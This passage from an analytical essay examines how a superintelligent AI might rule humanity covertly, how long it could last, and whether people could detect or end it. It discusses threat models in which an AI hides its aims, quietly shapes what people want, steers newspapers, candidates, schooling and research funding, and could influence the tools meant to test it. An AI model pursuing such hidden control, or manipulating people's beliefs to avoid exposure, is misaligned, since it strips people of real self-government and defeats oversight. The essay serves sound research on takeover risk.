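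When the watchman enforced a rule the founders had written, it would only be carrying out their choice. But no treaty could cover every dispute over technologies and territories that didn't yet exist. The more of these disputes the watchman had to settle by its own judgment, the more it would govern, even if it never went beyond keeping the peace.

### How open rule could become hidden

An AI that sought power patiently would hide its aims from the beginning, because people who knew them would try to stop it. Gradual disempowerment would happen in full view, but each step might look like an ordinary way to save money or time. People would still hold the offices and sign the laws afterwards, so everyone would assume that these officials were in charge, and any ruler that then emerged would be hidden from the start. A handoff would usually begin openly, at least among those who agreed to it,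 although a company could hand its own decisions to AI without telling the public.

If people openly handed power to an AI, the arrangement could still become hidden because they forgot about it. Suppose a parliament asks an AI to plan for the long term but keeps the right to reject its plans. Members sometimes object, but they accept the plans once the AI explains its reasons. After 60 years, nobody can remember parliament rejecting one. Schoolbooks describe the plans as decisions of parliament, which they legally are, and call the AI an adviser. Few people now know that the AI is in effect deciding, though nobody has lied about it.

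The AI might also encourage them to forget out of kindness, since people who felt in charge might be happier and obstruct good plans less often. Calvin attributes a similar motive to Asimov's Machines. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues formally that a single AI concerned with people's welfare, with no competitors and no bad intentions, could rationally leave them with authority in name only.

People might also know that they had a ruler without knowing how much it controlled. Neyman suggests that if countries refused to give the night watchman enough military power, it could prevent wars through diplomacy and other soft power. Such a watchman might find it easier to make a warlike party unpopular ten years before an invasion than to argue with the party's generals in the final week. It could favour certain newspapers, candidates and history lessons to keep the peace, as people had asked it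 to. People who knew that the watchman existed might still think that voters had turned against war by themselves.

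## Could it last for thousands or millions of years?

An AI ruler that kept its goals and had no strong rivals could plausibly last for thousands of years. To last for millions, it would need a chance of failure so small that nobody could confirm it by observation. The argument that AI could last so much longer than human regimes starts from the reasons those regimes ended.

### Why regimes have ended

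Rulers have lost power because they died, their supporters deserted them, their subjects revolted, foreigners conquered them, or something happened that they had not planned for. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman review these causes in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their local allies destroyed it. Foreigners can also weaken a regime without invading. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that communist officials in the Soviet Union lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. New inventions can also unsettle a regime, as the printing press did by helping Protestantism spread.

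Experts disagree about how much longer dictators would rule if they didn't age. Caplan told the 80,000 Hours podcast that an immortal Stalin would have an 80% chance of still ruling Russia, but an analysis by Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, suggests that the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer without ageing. That average could still include a few dictators who would have lasted for centuries.

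States seem to weaken with age even when they replace their leaders. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues tested this in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), using records of 324 premodern states over five thousand years. A state's risk of ending rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off, and a few states lasted for millennia. The immediate causes were conquest, coups and droughts, which older states seem to have been less able to withstand. An AI ruler would therefore have to both survive for a long time and avoid whatever made those states fragile.

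### What AI would change

Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove each cause. By AGI they mean AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, which is less demanding than superintelligence. They think AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen goal "for at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years". They are most confident about millions of years on Earth. They also think it is more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if aliens did not interfere, and that anyone should give this at least a 20% chance of being feasible. These claims are about what is possible, and give little indication of how likely anyone is to do it.

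The argument has several assumptions:

- The builders can give AI systems roughly the goals they intend, even if this is slow and expensive.
- Most of the world's economic and military powers support the institution at the start and let it defend itself.
- The institution tries to stay dominant.
- Small computing errors in different machines are mostly independent of one another.
- No stronger alien civilisation arrives, and no physical event destroys everything.

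Some hidden rulers would not satisfy the first two conditions. Finnveden and colleagues leave aside an AI that takes over with goals nobody intended. Such an AI would want to keep its goals as much as any human founder would, but would have to work out for itself how to pass them on to its successors. A ruler that emerged from gradual disempowerment would also have to become dominant without the founding agreement the argument relies on.

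If the assumptions hold, death and disloyalty become much smaller problems. An AI can move to new hardware when its old machines wear out. It can also replace human soldiers and officials, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a regime could secure permanent loyalty far more easily from AI supporters than from human ones.

### Keeping the same goals

Written laws preserve only a little of what their writers wanted. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about gene editing. An AI institution could store a whole mind that understood the institution's goal, and ask that mind about new cases.

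Copies would protect the stored mind from damage. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted in a year. Machines compare three copies every year, follow the majority, and repair any copy that disagrees. The vote fails only if at least two copies go wrong in the same year. If p is the chance that one copy goes wrong, the chance of this is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p = 0.001, this comes to about 3 in a million a year, so the vote would still fail about three times in a million years. With five copies, the chance falls to about 1 in 100 million a year, and the goal would have a 99% chance of surviving a million years intact. Extra copies take few resources, so ordinary damage is not a serious obstacle.

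The calculation depends on the copies failing independently. If a virus had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of corrupting every copy at once, a thousand copies would be no safer from it than three. Keeping the copies far apart protects them against earthquakes, but not against a flaw they all share.

Keeping an AI's goals fixed while it learns is harder than protecting its stored data. Error correction can protect the data, but even if the AI processes that data perfectly, its goals could still change, just as a new argument can change what a person wants. Suppose a ruler's founders told it to help people flourish, and 3,000 years later most people want to move their minds into computers. The ruler would have to decide whether the minds in computers would still be people, and whether they would be flourishing.

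Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the ruler could start fresh copies of its original mind and tell them only what they needed to know. It could give each copy the facts in a different order, to check that the order did not determine their answers. Copies that knew less could question those that knew more and report any that seemed to have abandoned the goal. The ruler could also test its working AIs in simulated crises and regularly reset them to an earlier state.

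These methods work best against random drift. They would not help if every copy found the same bad argument convincing, because all the copies would vote for it. A cautious ruler could refuse to consider arguments that had this effect, and in the extreme it could stop all progress in philosophy and technology. That would make its goals more secure, but it would also preserve any mistakes its founders had made.

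### Staying in power

Finnveden and colleagues think a ruler with loyal AIs would mainly have to stop people from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power, or leaving to settle space beyond its reach.

A superintelligent ruler could watch everyone if it could afford the computing power. In 2022, it cost roughly $10 an hour to rent about as much computing power as a human brain uses. At that price, a full-time AI watcher for each of ten billion people would cost about $880 trillion a year, many times the world's economic output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade. Even at the slowest of these rates, the cost would fall to about $24 trillion a year after 20 years, which a much richer world could pay. Finnveden and colleagues expect that far less surveillance would be enough. They are less sure about defending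 against hacking, because an attack could spread further in a world with one centre of power.

### How small must the risk be?

Even a very secure ruler would face some risk, and small risks add up. If a regime has the same chance r of ending each century, its chance of lasting n centuries is (1 − r)ⁿ.

| Chance of ending in each century | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years | Lasts 100,000 years | Lasts 1 million years |
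|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | Almost zero |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.007% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 93% | 50% |

A regime with a 1% risk of collapse per century would be very stable by historical standards, and would probably outlast any government that exists today. But its chance of lasting a million years, or 10,000 centuries, would be only about 2 in 10^44. For an even chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to be about 0.007% per century.

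The risk from natural disasters alone might exceed that. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural events have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying humanity or its civilisation this century. If that risk never changed, civilisation would have only a 37% chance of surviving a million years. An AI could run on nuclear power if dust blocked the sun, but people would still need food, and the AI would have to keep them alive to go on steering their civilisation.

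Nobody could confirm from experience that the risk was low enough. People would have to watch a regime for more than four million years without a failure to be 95% sure, from its record alone, that its risk of failing was below 0.007% a century. Anyone confident sooner would have to rely on understanding how the system worked.

However, compounding an average estimate of the risk over many centuries understates a regime's chance of survival. Suppose there is an 80% chance that its risk of ending is 1% a century and a 20% chance that the risk is practically zero. The average is 0.8% a century, which would make lasting a million years almost impossible. Yet the regime has about a 20% chance of lasting that long, because its risk may be practically zero. Most of the disagreement about very long rule is therefore about whether a regime with almost no risk of ending is possible.

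### Could a ruler become safer over time?

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that a regime's yearly risk of losing power could fall over time. A government that was secure for 10 years could use that time to secure itself for another 20, and then use those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each period were twice as long as the last, the government would need to survive only 17 periods to last more than a million years. With a 5% risk in each period, it would have a 42% chance of lasting that long. The first few decades would therefore carry more risk than any later century.

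MacAskill describes several developments that could help a ruler to do this. Some of them give people or AIs more control over the future:

- AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely.
- Rulers could stop dying.
- People could choose the values of the AIs they build, and perhaps of their own children.
- People could alter their own minds, so that a religious zealot, for example, could make doubt impossible.

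Other developments would reduce disruption. Society might eventually discover nearly every possible technology, after which no invention could upset the order. One power might dominate the world, or defence might become so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer anyone. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that defence may have this advantage between stars because the distances are so great, and because defenders could hide behind clouds of dust and threaten to destroy whatever an attacker wanted. In that case, several rulers might each keep their own stars for ever, with no single power above them.

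MacAskill expects events this century to reduce the variance in the future's value by about a third. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If a very good future and a worthless one were equally likely today, reducing the variance by a third would shift the odds to about 79 to 21 in favour of one or the other. MacAskill thinks most of the reduction will come from events other than human extinction or the loss of control to AI. His figure is a judgement, not the result of a model, and it covers every kind of lasting influence, including hidden rule.

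### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would keep anyone's values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of an earlier book by MacAskill, he points out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't die either, but it changes and decays. He also doubts that one AI would suddenly overtake everyone else, and thinks immortal beings could go on competing.

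Hanson's most original objection is that a world government might rot. *Will World Government Rot?* observes that large software systems become harder to change as programmers add features, because each part comes to depend on many others, and that people usually end up replacing the whole system. Legal systems also grow more tangled, older firms grow more slowly, and empires rise and fall. But biospheres and industries with many competing firms tend to keep improving, because better members replace worse ones. A single world ruler might be more like an old firm than a healthy industry, and it would have no competitor to replace it.

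Finnveden and colleagues have a partial answer. An AI institution could check whether it had strayed from its original goals by consulting exact copies of its original mind, whereas a firm can't bring back its founders. It could also rewrite its tangled software from scratch, which cheap AI labour would make easier than it is for human programmers. The Roman emperor Justinian did something similar when he had his empire's laws simplified. But each rewrite could accidentally change the institution's goal. Even if rot did set in, a clumsy ruler with no rivals might survive for a very long time, though it would be less able to cope with a disaster.

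Hanson also expects any ruler of Earth to meet competition from other civilisations in roughly a billion years. His estimate comes from the model of "grabby" aliens that he and three colleagues set out in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). Grabby civilisations expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control, and die out only if others displace them. Since nobody has seen such a region, these civilisations must expand very fast if they exist. The model also explains why humans appeared so early in the history of the universe, because later civilisations would have fewer places left in which to arise.

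A billion years is a thousand times as long as a million, so this objection weakens claims about trillions of years much more than claims about millions. Finnveden and colleagues accept that aliens are the most likely threat to an otherwise stable order over the longest periods. But if defence is easier than attack, the ruler might keep its territory even after meeting aliens.

### What subtlety adds

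People who live well and run their own affairs have less reason to revolt. If they do get angry, they will probably blame the wrong people. After a bad harvest or an unpopular war, they could vote out their government and feel that they had changed something, while the real ruler stayed in power. MacAskill expects that even an open dictatorship with advanced AI might not need to watch its citizens, because it could design them to approve of it. A subtle ruler that shaped children's values could do something similar more slowly.

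This advantage would help most in the early decades, when the ruler might still be weak enough to lose to a revolt. It matters little to a ruler that could easily defeat any revolt.

Hidden rule can also end through exposure, even if the ruler stays in power. Suppose a ruler has a 0.1% chance per century of losing power and a separate 1% chance per century of being exposed. It would have a 90% chance of keeping power for 10,000 years, but only a 33% chance of keeping both its power and its secret for that long.

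Leaving people free creates a further risk, because they do things that nobody planned. An open tyrant can ban a whole field of research, but a subtle ruler would have to notice the dangerous project and arrange for it to run out of money. Suppose people pursue 100 lines of research, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance per century of producing something that ends the ruler's control. The combined risk would be about 0.1% per century, so the ruler would probably last 10,000 years but almost certainly not a million.

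A superintelligence might reduce this risk by staying far ahead of human science. Predicting an invention in detail is hard without already having invented it, so a ruler that had made all the important discoveries first would seldom be surprised by human research. Its scientific lead would help it less in predicting a new religion or a change in what people found shameful, since these depend on how millions of people respond to one another.

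Freedom might also make the order more durable. If Hanson is right that competition keeps systems healthy, a ruler that let companies, cities and ideas compete would have a more inventive society to draw on in a crisis. One commenter on his essay suggested that a successful world government would deal with global threats, guarantee human rights, and leave most other things alone.

### A fixed society or a changing one

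Lasting rule could mean that society hardly changes, or that it changes constantly without crossing certain limits. In a fixed society, people a million years from now would have much the same laws, machines and beliefs as their ancestors. In a changing one, languages, religions and governments might come and go, but the population would never exceed ten billion and nobody would settle another planet. MacAskill counts both as lock-in, since a society can keep changing while confined to a narrow range of paths.

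Finnveden and colleagues think lasting control is most plausible in a society that doesn't change, because a ruler that meets nothing new has few reasons to change its mind. But it would be hard to stop all change subtly. People would notice if science stood still for a thousand years, unless the ruler had also changed their expectations of science. A society that never developed space travel would also die out when the Earth becomes uninhabitable for complex life, in one or two billion years.

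A fixed society has trouble much sooner if its surroundings change. In the model from *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, AI assistants pull people towards their past values while the values that would serve them best keep changing. If the best values move at a steady rate v, the equations imply that people's own values end up behind them by a distance of

(v/w) × (1 + α/λ)

Here w is how quickly people learn from experience, α is how strongly the AI pulls on them, and λ is how quickly the AI updates its picture of what they value. Suppose the best values move 0.1 points a year and people close 5% of the gap each year. Without AI, they would be 2 points behind. With an AI whose pull is 0.2, they would be 22 points behind if it updates by 2% a year, but 2.8 points behind if it updates by 50% a year. So if a ruler held people to old values, they would become steadily worse suited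 to the world unless the ruler also kept the world from changing.

A ruler that enforced only a few limits would avoid much of this trouble, because people could adapt in every other way. It would also have fewer things to measure and correct. But it would have to choose its limits well, centuries before anyone knew what they would exclude. A limit of ten billion people is clear enough today, but it would be much less clear if people could copy their minds. If the ruler counted every copy as a person, it might forbid something harmless, and if it counted none, the number of copies might grow without limit.

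The ruler might also leave out a limit that turned out to matter. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson worries about a capable world government whose only goals are to preserve itself and please its residents. It might block every rival while changes in culture "shrink us comfortably toward extinction". This could take far less than a million years. If each generation were 10% smaller than the one before, and generations were 30 years apart, ten billion people would become about 300 million in 1,000 years, and the last person would die after about 6,600 years.

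## Could the people under it remain a vital part of it?

People could flourish under a superintelligent ruler that cared about them, and they could decide many lesser questions for themselves. But the ruler would probably stop needing them. That prediction is based mainly on economic models. The claims about influence and flourishing are based on reasoning and on history, which includes no ruler that surpassed its subjects at everything.

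### What would an hour of human work be worth?

The usual economic reason to expect that people would still have work is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose an AI can make either 100 units of good A or 100 units of good B in an hour, while a woman can make either 1 unit of A or 5 units of B. If she spends an hour making 5 units of B and trades them to the AI for 4 units of A, she gets four times as much A as she could have made herself. The AI gains too, because in the three minutes it would have spent making 5 units of B, it can make 5 units of A, one more than it gave her.

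However, nobody would pay more than 5 cents for an hour of her work, because the AI can make the same 5 units of B for 5 cents. If a day's food cost $2, ten hours of work would buy a quarter of it. And if the AI had to spend more than three minutes checking each hour of her work, it would do better to make the goods itself. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* points out that the principle shows both sides benefit from trade, but not how they share the benefit.

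*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do every kind of work and computing power grows without limit. Some work, such as producing food and energy, is a bottleneck, so the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Other work, perhaps including crafts, literature and hospitality, is supplementary. In the model, AI eventually takes on all the bottleneck work, because any task that only people could do would hold back everything else. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only where they do it so cheaply that it isn't worth automating. A worker never earns more than the cost of the computing power that could replace her, which is the 5 cents in the example.

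That cap could still be high if replacing a person took a lot of computing power. Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AI, provided that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. Otherwise, some workers could do better by moving to a zone without AI and producing things the old way. But wages would stop keeping up with the economy. Let H be the computing power needed to replace all human workers, and Q the computing power the economy already has. Labour's share of income can't exceed

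H/(Q + H)

If there are ten billion people, and replacing each takes 10^18 operations a second, the top of Restrepo's range for a human brain, then H is 10^28. Once Q reached 10^30, people would earn at most about 1% of all income, and if half of them stopped working, output would fall by no more than about 0.5%. Restrepo cites an estimate that Q could one day reach 10^54, and writes that in such an economy "we would not be missed".

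The zone without AI would need land, energy and tools, and Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if these are scarce too. *Wages under superintelligence* argues that AIs would outbid people for machinery, leaving people with only what they could earn with their bare hands. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar argument about land. In its model, if labour (human and AI) and capital both grow n-fold while land and technology stay the same, wages are multiplied by n^(−c), where c measures how much output depends on land. If c is 0.1, a thousandfold expansion halves wages. Better technology could make up for this, but it can't improve for ever. Epoch AI guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

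*AGI will not make labor worthless* is more hopeful. It argues that people are so different from AIs that specialising and trading would make them more productive, and that AI owners would spend some of their profits on things other people make. But it admits that this doesn't guarantee high wages. Full employment wouldn't show that people were still needed either, because in the models of *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), even a basic AGI can lower wages without putting anyone out of work.

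People might be needed longest for checking what AI does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls them "verifiers of last resort", but predicts that fewer and fewer experts will be good enough to do this as AI improves. A superintelligence might eventually do work that no human could check.

None of this would make people less valuable in themselves. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) calls it a category error to treat lost wages as a loss of human worth.

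### Other reasons to keep people

A ruler might keep people in case its machines failed. The pseudonymous essayist A. Nobody suggests that people could repair a superintelligence after a solar flare or an electromagnetic pulse. Suppose that each century there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that disables every machine but spares people, and that people would manage to restart the ruler half the time. Over a million years, keeping people would raise its chance of surviving such disasters from 37% to 61%. But spare machines deep underground or on other planets might protect it better. People might decide they didn't want their ruler back, and those who had relied on AI all their lives might have no idea how to repair it. A. Nobody concedes that a superintelligence wouldn't truly need human caretakers.

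In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) writes directly to future AIs, listing reasons to keep people alive. An AI might find a use for people later, and couldn't easily bring them back if it had killed them. Each person has unique information, and an AI might even want to trade people, or information about them, with alien AIs. Keeping everyone alive would also take few resources. At 10 tons of space station per person, ten billion people would need about one part in 60 billion of the Earth's mass.

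Most of these reasons would justify keeping far fewer people than are alive today, as *An appeal to AI superintelligence* observes. Some would not require living people at all. Turchin estimates that a few milligrams of advanced computer memory could store the information about humanity, so a ruler that wanted only that information could keep an archive instead of people.

Living people could still produce ideas and values that no archive contained. A ruler that was unsure what was worth wanting might learn from people who had worked it out for themselves. But the more it shaped their wants, the less it would learn from them, because they would increasingly repeat its own opinions. This gives a ruler one practical reason to leave people alone.

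A ruler might also need people to make its decisions legitimate. Soldiers and officials who would not obey a machine may obey a parliament, and a hidden ruler needs someone else to sign the laws. That gives the people who sign some bargaining power, but only while someone who could resist the ruler still cares about their signatures. A ruler with its own robots and factories could manage without those signatures, unless other AIs had agreed to respect only decisions that people had approved.

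The remaining reason is that the ruler might care about people. If Anyone Builds It's *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* compares people to horses, whose numbers fell by more than 80% from their peak around 1910. A few remained useful, and others survived because people loved them. It argues that people couldn't stay useful to a superintelligence, so their survival would depend on whether it cared about them, and that an AI built in a rush probably wouldn't. If Thorstad is right that AIs learn a good deal of morality from human writing, the ruler is more likely to care. Even slight concern might be enough, because keeping people would take so little of its resources. By Turchin's estimate, an AI that controlled the galaxy and devoted a millionth of its resources to people would give them the energy of 100,000 stars.

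### Influence that fades

People whose ruler shapes their wants can change what happens next year without influencing what happens next century. Suppose a ruler steers public support for space travel toward 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, and each point of support brings the space agency $1 billion a year. A popular film raises support to 50, and parliament adds $10 billion to the agency's annual budget. The ruler then uses school lessons, news and advice to ministers to close a tenth of the remaining gap between actual support and 40 each year. Just over half of the extra support is gone after seven years, and almost all of it is gone after 50.

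But the film still led to about $100 billion in extra funding over the years, which might pay for a giant telescope that would still be there when opinion had returned to 40. So people can have lasting influence through anything they make permanent before the ruler changes their minds back. A ruler that wanted to keep them on Earth could let them build the telescope, but it would have to prevent them from founding a colony that could support itself.

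If the ruler didn't care what languages people spoke, a poet could also change the way they talked for a thousand years.

### How to measure influence

A society can have a lot of influence now and still be likely to lose it for good. In October 2026 Sienicki and Sienicki proposed treating these as separate quantities. The first, H(t), runs from 0 to 1 and describes how much effective influence people have at time t. They have it if they can in practice shape the important aims of AI systems, challenge decisions and change the arrangements. The other is a probability:

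Q = P(people avoid permanent loss of influence | F)

F is a hazardous process, such as handing more and more decisions to AI. People who lose their influence but later regain it count as having avoided permanent loss. The two numbers can differ widely, as these invented cases show.

| | Q is high | Q is low |
|---|---|---|
| **H is high** | A democracy that can replace its AI advisers | A democracy that is forgetting how to govern without them |
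| **H is low** | A country under an emergency government that will soon step down | A people under a secure hidden ruler |

Sienicki and Sienicki don't offer a way to calculate H, and they leave open how to treat unequally divided influence. They also point out that a long loss of influence isn't necessarily permanent. To show that a loss is permanent, someone would have to explain why people could never regain their influence.

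Both quantities would be hard to estimate if the ruler were hidden. Voters could still replace ministers and courts could still overturn their decisions, so an observer might put H near 1. She would probably put Q too high as well, because she wouldn't know there was a ruler. H also needs a time scale. The film's audience had a good deal of influence over the next budget and almost none over the budget 50 years later, so one figure can't describe both.

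Another approach might detect a ruler that shaped people's wants. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) bases its measure on how well people could achieve a wide variety of possible goals, including goals they don't currently have. Suppose a ruler allows only one of ten possible futures and teaches everyone to want it. Everyone gets what they want, but a simple version of the measure would score them 10%, because they could have achieved only one of the ten goals they might have had.

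Heitzig and Potham suggest that AI systems should aim to increase this kind of power, and their measure gives a lower score when a few people have most of it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops the idea and admits that the aim might create undesirable incentives. One could be to manipulate people's beliefs, because the measure takes those beliefs into account. The paper also leaves out people's ability to affect one another's power, which is a large part of politics.

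### Would science, art and politics stay alive?

Art would probably suffer least from a ruler that could do it better. Computers have been able to beat the best human chess players since the 1990s, but people still play chess, and they follow human champions much more than machines. Similarly, a woman might sing to her father even though others sing better. Under a hidden ruler, though, some kinds of art might never find an audience. For example, a novelist whose work would make readers want to go to Mars might have unusual trouble finding a publisher.

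Science depends more on results. A mathematician who wants to understand a proof can enjoy it even if a machine found it first, but a doctor who has spent 20 years looking for a cure may be disappointed to learn that the ruler could have found it in an afternoon. If the ruler is hidden, she won't know this, but she may spend those 20 years on research that the ruler will never allow to succeed.

Hiding facts would damage science more than limiting what people could build. Discoveries are connected, so a ruler that wanted to prevent a cheap rocket engine might have to keep chemists from understanding a whole type of combustion. The chemists would then also miss a better furnace, and their theories would fail in ways they couldn't explain. If the ruler instead let them understand the chemistry but made the engine too expensive to build, engineering would suffer but science could remain healthy.

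Politics can stay alive as long as something important depends on it. Even if the ruler had settled the largest questions, people could still argue about schools, rents, policing and marriage, and their decisions would have real effects. But if the ruler quietly prevented every serious mistake, politicians might become less capable because they would never have to correct one.

Surveys of happiness would not show whether people were flourishing, because the ruler could have shaped what satisfied them. A better sign would be whether they still mastered difficult skills and started projects that nobody had suggested to them. Many people in the Culture do, although Heath doubts that it matters.

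### The princely states of India

The princely states of British India show how people can govern much of their own lives under a stronger power. There were more than 500, and together they had roughly two-fifths of India's land and a quarter of its people. Indian princes ruled them with the advice of British officials called residents.

The arrangement grew out of trade. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a collection of historical analogies for the dangers of superintelligence, describes how the East India Company began as a trading firm and gradually came to keep an army, collect taxes and govern. In treaties of 1798 and 1800, the Nizam of Hyderabad agreed to pay for Company troops on his territory and gave up an independent foreign policy. Other princes signed similar treaties, which protected them from their neighbours but left them dependent on the British.

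A resident usually gave his advice in private, and the prince issued the orders in his own name. Everyone at court knew that the prince might lose his throne if he refused too often. The British also had gentler methods. They decided whether to recognise an heir, influenced the choice of ministers, and ranked princes by the number of guns fired in their salute. They also helped educate future rulers at schools such as Mayo College, which opened in the 1870s for the sons of princes.

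Education did not always produce the ruler the British wanted. In 1875 they accused Malhar Rao of Baroda of trying to poison the resident. The commission that heard the case was divided, so the British deposed him for misgovernment instead. They replaced him with 12-year-old Sayajirao and gave the boy an English tutor. Sayajirao became a celebrated reformer who made primary education compulsory, and British officials later suspected him of sympathising with Indian nationalists.

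The states made many important decisions. They ran their own courts, police and schools, and set most of their own taxes. Mysore created a representative assembly in 1881, and in 1936 Travancore opened its state temples to Hindus of every caste. But some princes neglected their subjects, and British protection made those princes harder to overthrow. The British controlled defence and foreign relations and had the last word on who ruled.

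In return, the empire got cheap government, money, soldiers and allies. The senior civil service for all of India had only about a thousand members, so the British could hardly have run every state themselves. Annexing states such as Jhansi and Awadh helped to provoke the revolt of 1857. Many other princes stayed loyal, and the governor-general, Lord Canning, compared them to breakwaters in a storm. The princes were safer after the revolt because the empire needed them, and the British promised to annex no more territory.

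The arrangement ended in 1947, when Britain, weakened by war and facing a mass independence movement, left India. Its treaties with the princes lapsed. Nearly all the states soon joined India or Pakistan, often under pressure, and the Indian army took Hyderabad in 1948. Few princes could have defended their independence, since they had relied on British protection for generations.

### Where the comparison breaks down

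The British left the princely states so much freedom largely because they needed local people to govern, fight and pay taxes. A superintelligence could make as many copies of itself as its computers could run, so it wouldn't have to bargain with a prince to save on officials. The British also had rivals, voters at home and a country to go back to. A resident served for a limited time and often depended on courtiers who could mislead him, whereas an AI might watch the same court for a thousand years.

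There was also less secrecy in India. The public might not know what a resident had advised, but the princes knew who was stronger. A hidden ruler's ministers might think they were simply following good advice.

People under a superintelligence might be better off in one respect than the subjects of an empire. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that conquerors often mistreated people to get something out of them, while a fully developed superintelligence would have no use for people and so no reason to exploit them. But for the same reason, it would lose nothing by neglecting them.

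India therefore shows that people can run many of their own affairs for about 150 years while outsiders decide the largest questions. But it gives little reason to expect a superintelligence to allow this, because Britain's main reason for allowing it would not apply.

### Which combinations could last?

Any arrangement that depends on people being needed would last only until machines could do the work more cheaply. Workers who win a say in government because their labour is needed would lose that leverage, though people forced to work, such as rowers chained in a galley, would benefit from no longer being needed. Laws and customs might preserve people's influence for a while after their work stopped mattering, but under gradual disempowerment those would weaken too.

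Arrangements that depend on the ruler's goals could last much longer, since a superintelligence might keep its goals for thousands of years.

| What people have | What would sustain it | How long it might last |
|---|---|---|
| They are needed, but have no influence and live badly | Work that machines can't do as cheaply | Until the machines improve |
| They are needed, have influence and flourish | Their power to withhold work or consent | Until the machines improve, or somewhat longer |
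| They flourish, but have almost no influence | A ruler that values their welfare | As long as the ruler and its goals |
| They flourish and decide lesser questions | A ruler that also values their freedom to decide | As long as the ruler and both goals |
| They have none of the three | Nothing but the ruler's indifference | Until the ruler wants their land or energy |

Lasting influence over the largest questions isn't in the table, because people who had it would be ruling themselves.

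People would come closest to being a vital part of their civilisation if they flourished and made smaller decisions themselves. But a ruler that cared only about their welfare would tend to reduce their influence over time. To keep them healthy, it might first steer what they ate, then what farmers grew, and then who could own a farm. Each step might make people healthier. The ruler would have a reason to stop only if it also cared whether people made these decisions themselves, even when they made them badly.

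## Could the people under it find out, and could they end it?

A clumsy ruler would probably be discovered eventually, but a careful one might leave no evidence that anyone could recognise. People who did find out could end its rule only if they could still manage without it and it couldn't talk them out of trying. Nobody has ever had to look for a superintelligence, so this section relies on statistics, tests on much weaker AI systems, and argument.

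### One history, two explanations

If nobody has settled another planet 300 years from now, a historian could explain this by slow launch licences, a cheaper engine that nobody funded and reluctant taxpayers, without mentioning a ruler. She would find the same letters and accounts in the archives even if a superintelligence had arranged all three, because it would have worked through officials who had genuine reasons for what they did.

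A ruler that blocks every route to Mars inevitably makes failure more common than it would otherwise be. But to detect this, the historian has to know how often projects would fail without interference, and she has only one history to look at. Suppose that 20 attempts at a cheap engine all failed, while 30% of comparable projects in other fields succeeded. If each attempt also had a 30% chance of success, the chance that all 20 would fail is about 0.08%, which looks suspicious. However, if she searched through 10,000 kinds of project, she should expect about eight to show a run this bad by luck alone. Cheap engines may also be harder to build than the projects she compared them with.

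People often blame ordinary misfortune on hidden rulers. These mistakes would help a real hidden ruler, because anyone who came close to the truth would sound like the people who were wrong.

The historian would probably use an AI to search the archives, and that AI might belong to the ruler. Developers already face a mild version of this problem. In early 2026, Anthropic staff who were short of time used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it. Anthropic disclosed this and warned that a misaligned model could influence the tools meant to measure it, but did not consider that risk significant for Opus 4.6.

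### How large a study would it take?

Opinion surveys could in principle detect a nudge. Researchers would compare people whom the ruler had nudged with people it had left alone. Let σ be the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual opinions vary, and let d be the size of the nudge. A typical study aims for an 80% chance of finding a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For that, each group needs about

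n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/d²

people. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, this comes to roughly 9,800/d².

| Size of the nudge | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points, about the effect of one conversation with a persuasive chatbot | 98 |
| 1 point | 9,800 |
| 0.2 points, a year's nudge in the drift model | 245,000 |
| 0.1 points | 980,000 |

Researchers would need only about a fifth as many people if they had also surveyed the same people before the nudge, and the earlier answers predicted the later ones very closely (a correlation of 0.9). A world of ten billion could supply the full two million volunteers, but a worldwide ruler need not leave anyone unsteered to form the second group.

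Without such a group, researchers could only compare the present with the past. If the ruler moves opinion by 0.2 points a year and chance events move it up or down by about half a point a year, researchers would need around 49 years of perfectly accurate surveys for an 80% chance of detecting the steady shift. Even then, the trend alone would not show that a ruler caused it. Religious belief, for example, has declined for decades in much of Europe, and that decline can be explained without a hidden ruler.

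If a ruler held people's opinions in place, a different clue might be that those opinions changed much less than they normally would in response to wars and inventions. But some opinions are stable for ordinary reasons.

### Looking for hidden goals in the machines

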